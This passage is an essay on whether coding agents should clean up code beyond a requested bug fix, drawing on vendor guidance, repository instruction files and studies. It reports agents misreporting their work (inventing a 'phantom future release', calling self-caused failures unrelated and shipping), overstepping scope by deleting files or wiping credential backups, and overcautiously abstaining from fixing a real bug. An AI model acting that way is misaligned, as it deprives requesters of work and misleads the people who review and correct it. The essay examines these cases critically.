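An agent may also be confident that the user would approve of a cleanup. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user might decide as "a decision the user has already made". For the invoice code, this favors suggesting the new name and letting the developer choose.

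Some of OpenAI's practical advice encourages more independence. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. OpenAI suggests additional prompt text for developers who find that it stops too often. In one version, the developer tells the model to infer the scope of the task from the instructions and conversation, then finish the work.

In another suggested prompt, OpenAI tells the model that it needs no permission for "reversible tasks, read-only actions, reviews or fixes". A rename is reversible and correcting `sales_tax` is a fix, so a model could interpret this as permission for both. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because the same prompt describes the preparatory work as already authorized and necessary. A team that uses this wording should specify that "fixes" means fixes to the problem in the request.

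OpenAI warns in its guide to the newer GPT-6.2 models that they are more cautious and may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. This can be irritating in the middle of an agreed task, but it is close to what the Model Spec and Claude's constitution recommend for unrequested cleanup.

### Instructions about commits

The Codex prompts are more specific about protecting existing work than about dividing new work. In the GPT-5.3-Codex prompt, OpenAI forbids the agent from reverting changes it didn't make, unless the user asks. If someone has left unfinished edits in the billing file, for example, the agent should work around them. The agent also must not amend a commit unless explicitly asked.

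*System Prompt of Codex*, a repost of instructions for Codex, requires the agent to commit all its changes. Its Git instructions don't require a separate commit for each purpose. An agent could follow all of them and still put the invoice fix, the new variable name and a reformatted file in one commit.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* encourages users to divide complex work into smaller, focused tasks, which OpenAI says are easier for Codex to test and for people to review. The manual's sample request for a bug fix includes the constraint "Keep the fix minimal and add a regression test if feasible."

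### Instruction files in the repository

Teams can also put standing instructions in a file that the agent reads when it starts work. Codex uses `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`. These files often explain how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and what the team expects from a pull request. OpenAI recommends starting with the basics and adding a rule only after noticing repeated mistakes.

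A team that wanted to control cleanup might write:

```markdown
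## Scope

- Fix the bug in the request. Report other bugs without fixing them.
- Put any preparatory refactoring in its own commit, before the fix.
- Remove code that your change made unused.
- Mention older unused code, but leave it in place.
- Do not reformat lines that the task does not affect.
```

The third and fourth rules often appear together. Suppose the agent replaces `sales_tax` with another function, and nothing else in the file uses `sales_tax`. The agent should remove the now-unnecessary import as part of its change. If it also finds an old `estimate_total` function that nothing seems to call, it should mention the function and leave it there. The agent knows why the import is unused, but it may not know whether another program still depends on `estimate_total`.

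The captured Claude Code prompt was less precise about this. It included the instruction "If something is unused, delete it completely", without distinguishing code that was already unused from code that the agent's own change had made unused. The surrounding text discouraged agents from leaving traces of code they had removed, so Anthropic probably meant the second kind. Taken literally, though, the instruction could also justify deleting `estimate_total`.

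Codex can combine several `AGENTS.md` files, starting with the developer's personal file, then the one at the top of the repository, then any in the folders on the path down to the current folder. It gives the model each file as a user message before the developer's request. Later files override earlier ones. A developer who likes the boy scout rule could put it in their personal file, and maintainers who don't want incidental cleanup could override it in the repository's file.

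Anthropic advises teams to keep `CLAUDE.md` short, use most of it for surprises in the codebase, and leave out anything Claude can see for itself. By that standard, a project's policy on cleanup is often worth including. An agent that notices a badly formatted file can't tell from the code that the maintainers reject pull requests that only fix formatting.

Strongly worded limits can have unwanted effects. OpenAI urges developers to check their instruction files before using GPT-6 Astra, because it can be more sensitive to what they say. Provencher warns in OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that the model may stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue. His example for `AGENTS.md` lets the agent run a project's local tests and fix "failures caused by the requested change" without asking each time. This lets the agent finish the job without encouraging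 it to repair every failing test in the project.

Provencher also points out that contributors may use different models with the same repository. Instructions that help a less capable model can constrain GPT-6 Astra too much. A project that accepts outside contributions can't easily adjust the wording of its instructions for each model.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to follow `AGENTS.md` files closely, but OpenAI's guide gives no figures on how well the model follows limits on scope. In the experiments described earlier, instructions to limit edits worked much better on single functions than on whole codebases, where teams would rely on these files.

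## Which of these norms should a coding agent inherit?

A coding agent needs a default for repositories that have no rule about cleanup. Programmers developed both norms for human authors, who find splitting a change tedious and have to keep working with the code afterward. Agents differ from people in these and several other ways, so some of the reasons behind the norms may not apply to them.

### Is review time still scarce?

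Small diffs help because people have to read them, and on most teams they still do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company with widespread access to AI tools. The developers reported that AI-assisted changes had added to the burden on reviewers, and those who used AI for reviewing didn't find it any easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. AI review could still be helping them, since people who were already struggling may have been the quickest to adopt it, but it hasn't removed the shortage of reviewers' time.

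AI review may even give maintainers more to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each one. Part of the increase came from people opening many more pull requests in the first month.

Some teams have stopped reading every change. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose product is about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. People may review the team's pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Lopopolo still calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". The team saves that time by not reading most diffs, which a project can't do if its guidelines require human review, as Debian's do.

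### Splitting changes and postponing cleanup

The RucTangle experiment showed that splitting a change no longer has to be tedious, so an agent that renames `tax` has little reason to commit the rename together with the fix. But the reviewer still has just as much to read.

Fowler's main reason for cleaning up on the spot is that people forget the cleanups they postpone. An agent may forget them entirely once its session ends. However, it can file a note in seconds, and a scheduled job can act on the note later. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday removing what it called "AI slop" and couldn't keep up, so it wrote its preferences into the repository as rules. Codex tasks now regularly scan in the background for code that breaks the rules and open small refactoring pull requests, most of which take less than a minute to review. On a team with a job like this, an agent fixing an invoice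 can safely leave the mess for later.

Without one, an agent can use "later" as an excuse not to do the work. A developer writing for O'Reilly describes a model that deferred 11 of 15 code-review findings to a future release. The model had earlier admitted to inventing a "phantom future release" to put work into. *Agent Scope Evasion* summarizes a log from a GitHub issue of 173 occasions in 17 days when a coding agent tried to stop, asked for permission or declined to fix something. On 73 of those occasions, it used phrases such as "not caused by my changes".

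The log recorded phrases, so readers can't tell from it how often the agent was right that a bug was unrelated to its changes. The agent was also probably not at its best, since Anthropic later acknowledged that several changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 had made it worse, including a bug that made it seem forgetful, and had reversed them by April 20. Still, a bug report is useful only if it leads to something, such as an issue that a named person will see.

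### Who answers for the code?

Constant cleanup works best when a team owns its code together. In Fowler's *Refinement Code Review* (2021), everyone who later reads a piece of code is also a reviewer who may improve it. This depends on collective ownership, or at least a weak form of individual ownership. Owners also deal with the consequences of their changes, so a developer whose cleanup breaks invoicing gets called about it.

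An agent can't be reached after its session ends, so the person who requested or merged the change has to answer for it, including any parts they didn't ask for. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Most didn't object to AI authorship itself and were willing to spend time on a pull request if its scope was limited, somebody could explain and test it, and an identifiable person would maintain the code after it was merged.

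Projects are writing similar conditions into their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 118 of which had AI policies. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

The human author may feel less responsible too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% of respondents agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. Interviewees suggested that people feel less ownership of code that AI wrote. A pull request could therefore contain an unrequested cleanup that its author barely knows about.

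### Does an agent know why odd code is there?

*The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by addyo, describes agents changing code they don't understand because it was next to the task. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) warns that refactoring code without understanding why it was once necessary makes a system fragile.

The other mistake is to preserve everything. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, by subjunct, takes its name from Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before learning why it was built. Agents apply the principle to all code, including a feature that somebody added yesterday and now wants to replace. Each new change then works around restrictions that no longer matter, and soon nobody can easily tell which restrictions still matter.

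An agent can run `git blame` and read twenty commit messages faster than a developer can read two. If the history explains the separate refund discount, the agent may be better informed than a developer in a hurry. But it has no access to a reason that exists only in a contract or somebody's memory. Lopopolo's team responded by moving decisions from chat threads and documents into the repository. Where nobody has done that, there may be a reason for the code even if the agent can't find one.

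### One cleanup or two hundred

Under Martin's rule, a developer who fixes five bugs a week would also make five small improvements. If agents fix 50 bugs a week and make four improvements with each fix, reviewing the 200 improvements at two minutes each would take almost seven hours.

More cleanups bring more benefits, so volume alone isn't a reason to avoid them. But reviewers don't gain more hours, and an agent's mistakes may not be independent. Five developers will differ on what makes a good name, while an agent with one poor habit can repeat it throughout a codebase in a week. Lopopolo found that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones.

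Reports can become a burden too. According to Willison (2026), SQLite, a widely used database engine, received so many AI-generated bug reports on its forum that the project moved them to a separate one. If an agent reports every blemish in the billing file instead of fixing it, people have to read the reports instead of a longer diff.

### Five policies for one invoice

The table applies five possible policies to the problems in the invoice code. The last row uses Google's written rule as an example.

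| Policy | (a) Misleading name | (b) Duplicated block | (c) Rounding bug | (d) Formatting | What someone must read to merge the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix only, and report the rest | Report | Report | Report first | Leave | One changed line, its test and a short note |
| Also tidy the lines being edited | Report | Report | Report | Tidy the loop line only | The same, with slightly more change on that line |
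| Separate commits, same pull request | Own commit | Own commit | Report | Own commit | Everything, possibly hundreds of lines |
| Separate pull requests | Own pull request | Own pull request | Issue, or own pull request | Own pull request | One changed line and its test |
| Follow the written rule | With the fix | Usually separate | Separate | Usually separate | Four changed lines and a test |

**Fix only, and report the rest.** The person who asked for the fix receives the repair, a test and a reply such as this:

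```
Fixed invoice_total, which skipped the last item. Added a test.

Not changed:
- sales_tax drops fractions of a cent, so some totals are a cent low.
- refund_total repeats the discount calculation.
- The variable tax holds the subtotal.
```

The rounding bug comes first because it affects customers. Inconsistent formatting probably isn't worth mentioning, since anyone who opens the file can see it. The drawback is that the requester has to reply before the agent renames a variable, even if they might have preferred the agent to just rename it.

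**Also tidy the lines being edited.** This policy achieves almost nothing here, because the repair edits only the `for` line and the name `tax` isn't on it. An agent could rewrite the line as `for item in items:`, but it would then have to change three more lines that use `items[i]`. If the policy covers the whole function, the agent also renames `tax`, and the diff grows to four lines. A team that adopts this policy should specify whether it covers lines or functions.

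If the agent puts its changes in separate commits in the same pull request, the requester gets a well-organized history, and anyone who dislikes the shared discount function can ask the agent to drop that commit. But the fix can't merge until someone has read or removed the other commits. If the team squashes pull requests when merging, the separation is also lost. The agent should leave out the rounding correction, because the requester may not have the authority to approve it.

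With **separate pull requests**, the fix can merge today and the requester can close the others unread. This gives the requester the most control over finished cleanup, but it's a lot of process for one variable name. The agent should also base the rename on the fix, because the two will conflict if both start from the same commit.

**A coding agent should follow the project's written rule.** SQLite's is much stricter than Google's. According to its `AGENTS.md`, which Willison quotes, the project doesn't accept code written by agents but does accept their bug reports if they include a reproducible test case. An agent working on SQLite should therefore report even the missing invoice item, with a test that demonstrates it, and could attach a patch only to illustrate a possible fix.

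If a project has a rule, following it is the easiest policy to defend, because the people who will maintain the code have already decided. If it has no rule, fixing only the reported bug and mentioning the others does the least damage when the agent has misjudged what the requester wants. The requester can ask for the other fixes in one sentence, but would have to find any unwanted changes before removing them.

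### The case for cleaning up unasked

Code that agents maintain tends to decay. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites several studies in which code written by language models got worse as the models kept modifying it. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents also often write new versions of functions that already exist, and reviewers respond neutrally or even favorably. The duplication therefore builds up unnoticed, and someone may later fix a bug in one copy and miss the other.

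James Shore, a software consultant, makes the economic argument in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*. In his model, each month of writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. After 31 months, a team spends half its time on maintenance. If the team starts using an agent in the 36th month that doubles its output, and the new code is no easier to maintain, maintenance cancels out the gain after 19 months. Shore concludes that a team producing code twice as fast needs code that takes half as much work to maintain. He admits that the inputs are guesses, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them.

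Agents also reduce the time people spend on cleanup. In the earlier break-even example, the team recovered the 15 minutes spent on a cleanup at the ninth later visit. If an agent writes the cleanup and a person reviews it for two minutes, the total falls to 5 minutes, including 3 for possible faults, and the team recovers that time at the third visit. Willison argues in *AI should help us produce better code* that cleanup now takes so little effort that teams can have "a zero tolerance attitude to minor code smells", meaning small signs of poor structure.

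The most forceful written version of the rule is *Boy Scout Rule*, a policy jbaruch wrote for their own AI agents. It tells them that "pre-existing" is not a valid concept, and that "the state you observed is the state you own". Under the policy, agents should add small cleanups to the current pull request if its scope still makes sense. For larger problems, they should open a follow-up pull request or an issue, and the only wrong response is to leave no record. jbaruch measures the burden of cleanups in rounds of review rather than lines, so agents should include small ones in a round that is already happening and never start a new round just for them.

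This policy is better than its slogan suggests, because it gives the agent an alternative to ignoring a problem or fixing it silently. But counting rounds works only if the extra lines take almost no effort to read, which is true of a corrected typo and much less true of a change to a shared discount function.

Shore's argument shows that somebody has to clean up, but not that it should happen during an unrelated bug fix. Several of the people most enthusiastic about cleanup by agents assign it as a separate job. Willison tells an agent what to refactor, lets it work in the background, and discards the pull request if the result is bad. Lopopolo's team schedules cleanup. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), wants production code written by Claude to meet a higher standard than human code, and lists automated refactoring among the company's safeguards.

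The benefit of each cleanup may also be small. In commits where agents announced their refactoring, Horikawa and colleagues found slight improvements in the size and complexity of classes, but no consistent reduction in known design problems. The break-even point also depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes. If a cleanup has a 5% chance of causing a fault instead of 1%, it again doesn't break even until the ninth visit, which cancels the whole advantage of the agent needing less effort to write it.

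### The case for leaving it alone

Someone who asks for one repair hasn't authorized others. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat unrequested actions as a problem of authorization, separate from the agent's competence. They gave agents harmless tasks in two versions, with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never exceeded its task when the statement was present, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was removed.

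Qu and colleagues are concerned about actions such as deleting unrelated files and wiping an old backup of credentials. These are much worse than renaming a variable, but an agent could justify both kinds of change by assuming that the user would want things tidy. The experiment is also a good reason to write the limits down.

Practitioners mostly complain that agents' changes are too large. Balić (2026), in *Eager Agents*, describes asking for a small fix and getting changes to ten files when one was enough. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Wouldn't Stop* (2026) describes an agent that fixes an unreliable test in three minutes, then improves a helper function, renames a parameter and starts another refactoring, ending with 400 changed lines in 12 files. The article attributes this to a request that specified what to fix but not when to stop.

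A case from Imbue (2026) closely resembles the invoice example. One agent had written a correct fix, and an automated reviewer asked for more tests. A second, weaker agent added the tests but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which introduced a bug and broke an existing test. It then wrongly described the failure as unrelated to its changes and shipped the code.

Removing unneeded code afterward is hard. Goel and colleagues traced such code to the step that produced it and found that only 4% came from exploring or debugging, while 83% came from writing the fix itself, so it is rarely separate from the fix. When agents checked their own patches for unneeded code, they found 36% of it, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. It's better for the agent not to write the extra code in the first place. Zhu and colleagues, who measured excess editing on single functions, showed that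 training can teach models to make smaller edits.

Agents can also be too restrained. Researchers at ETH SRI, a Zurich laboratory, gave agents code containing an earlier failed fix and told them to repair the issue, or to abstain if somebody had already resolved it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted no change in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%, even though the bug was still there. This is a reason to avoid vague instructions to do less, but a weak argument for cleanup, since the agents failed at their assigned task.

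### What better evidence wouldn't settle

If agents' variable renames never broke anything and took no time to review, should an agent rename `tax` without asking?

Some people would still say no, because the requester decides what goes into the code and hasn't decided this. Others would say that anyone who delegates a bug fix also delegates the small judgments that come with it, as they would to a trusted colleague. Experiments on faults or review times can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much authority a request gives the agent. A team can settle it for itself by writing down its answer.

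Evidence can settle more of the practical questions. Agents can easily split changes, and a separate commit is easier to revert, so the case for keeping cleanup in its own commit doesn't depend on authority. The case for telling agents what kind of cleanup to do doesn't either. *CodeTaste*, by Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, found that agents can carry out well-specified refactorings. But when GPT-5.2 received only a general area to improve, it scored 7.9% for agreement with the refactorings that human developers had chosen, and 15.1% with a separate planning stage. Different choices aren't necessarily worse, and newer models may choose better, but a team that cares which cleanups it gets should specify them.

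The two views of authority also agree about the rounding bug. Even a trusted colleague would check with someone before changing what customers pay.

### When the fix needs preparation

Code with Jason recommends refactoring before or after a change, but never in the middle of one. An agent can follow this advice by putting preparatory refactoring in its own commit, ahead of the fix, with a message explaining what the refactoring makes easier.

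However, almost any cleanup can be described as preparation for a fix. In the earlier variation where `refund_total` contains the same faulty loop, the agent could skip the shared function and delete `- 1` in two places. Writing both versions takes the agent little effort, so it can submit the two-line repair, which is easier to backport, and offer the shared function as a follow-up. If the direct fix would be long or fragile, the preparation belongs in the pull request. If the preparation is many times larger than the fix, the agent should ask before going ahead.

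### When the agent finds something serious

While repairing the invoice, the agent might notice a security hole that lets any customer read another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. It would be irresponsible to mention this only in a list of minor observations. It would also be irresponsible to fix it quietly in the same pull request, because the people who need to check for past misuse might never hear about it.

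The agent should report the security hole immediately and prominently, and could prepare a separate fix for someone to approve. jbaruch's policy recommends a follow-up pull request or an issue for an unrelated security gap. In a public repository, either could reveal the hole to attackers before a fix is available, so the agent should use the project's private channel for security reports if there is one.

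Less serious bugs can interfere with the task in subtler ways. Say the agent writes a test for the missing item using prices that add up to 60, and the tax comes to 4.956. The correct total is 64.96, but `sales_tax` drops the fraction of a cent and makes it 64.95. If the agent wrote the test to expect 64.95, the test would pass but record the rounding bug as correct behavior. The agent should choose prices whose tax comes to a whole number of cents, and report the rounding bug.

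### When the agent has standing instructions to improve code

A standing instruction authorizes only the cleanup it plausibly covers. "Leave the code better than you found it" probably covers renaming `tax`. It doesn't clearly cover merging the discount calculations, and it shouldn't cover changing the tax.

Narrower instructions give better guidance. An agent skill (a reusable set of instructions) by jordancoin tells agents to rename a misleading variable or remove an unused import in a file they have opened, to keep cleanup in separate commits, and not to refactor code they don't understand. Under those rules, an agent repairing the invoice would submit two commits and leave `refund_total` alone until it knew why the discount code was separate. Lopopolo's team goes further and enforces many of its preferences with automated checks, so an agent doesn't have to guess what counts as an improvement.

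### When there is no one to ask

On Lopopolo's team, Codex often works on a single task for more than six hours, frequently while everyone is asleep. An agent working overnight can't ask whether the requester would like the new name, and waiting for an answer could leave it idle until morning.

A coding agent that has a question can usually finish the task without an answer. It can describe cleanup that the fix doesn't need in a note, or put it in a separate pull request that nobody has to merge. If the agent has to make an assumption to complete the repair, it should choose the option that is easier to undo and explain the choice in the pull request. Whoever starts the job can help by stating the task's limits and what counts as finished.

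An agent should be more cautious when it has permission to merge. An unwanted cleanup in an open pull request takes someone a few minutes to deal with in the morning, but one that the agent has already merged may have reached customers. Lopopolo's team lets cleanup merge automatically, but it has written rules, extensive automated checks and a product it built around them, and Lopopolo warns against assuming this will work elsewhere without similar investment. On a team without those safeguards, an agent with permission to merge could merge the one-line invoice repair overnight and leave the question about `sales_tax` for the morning.
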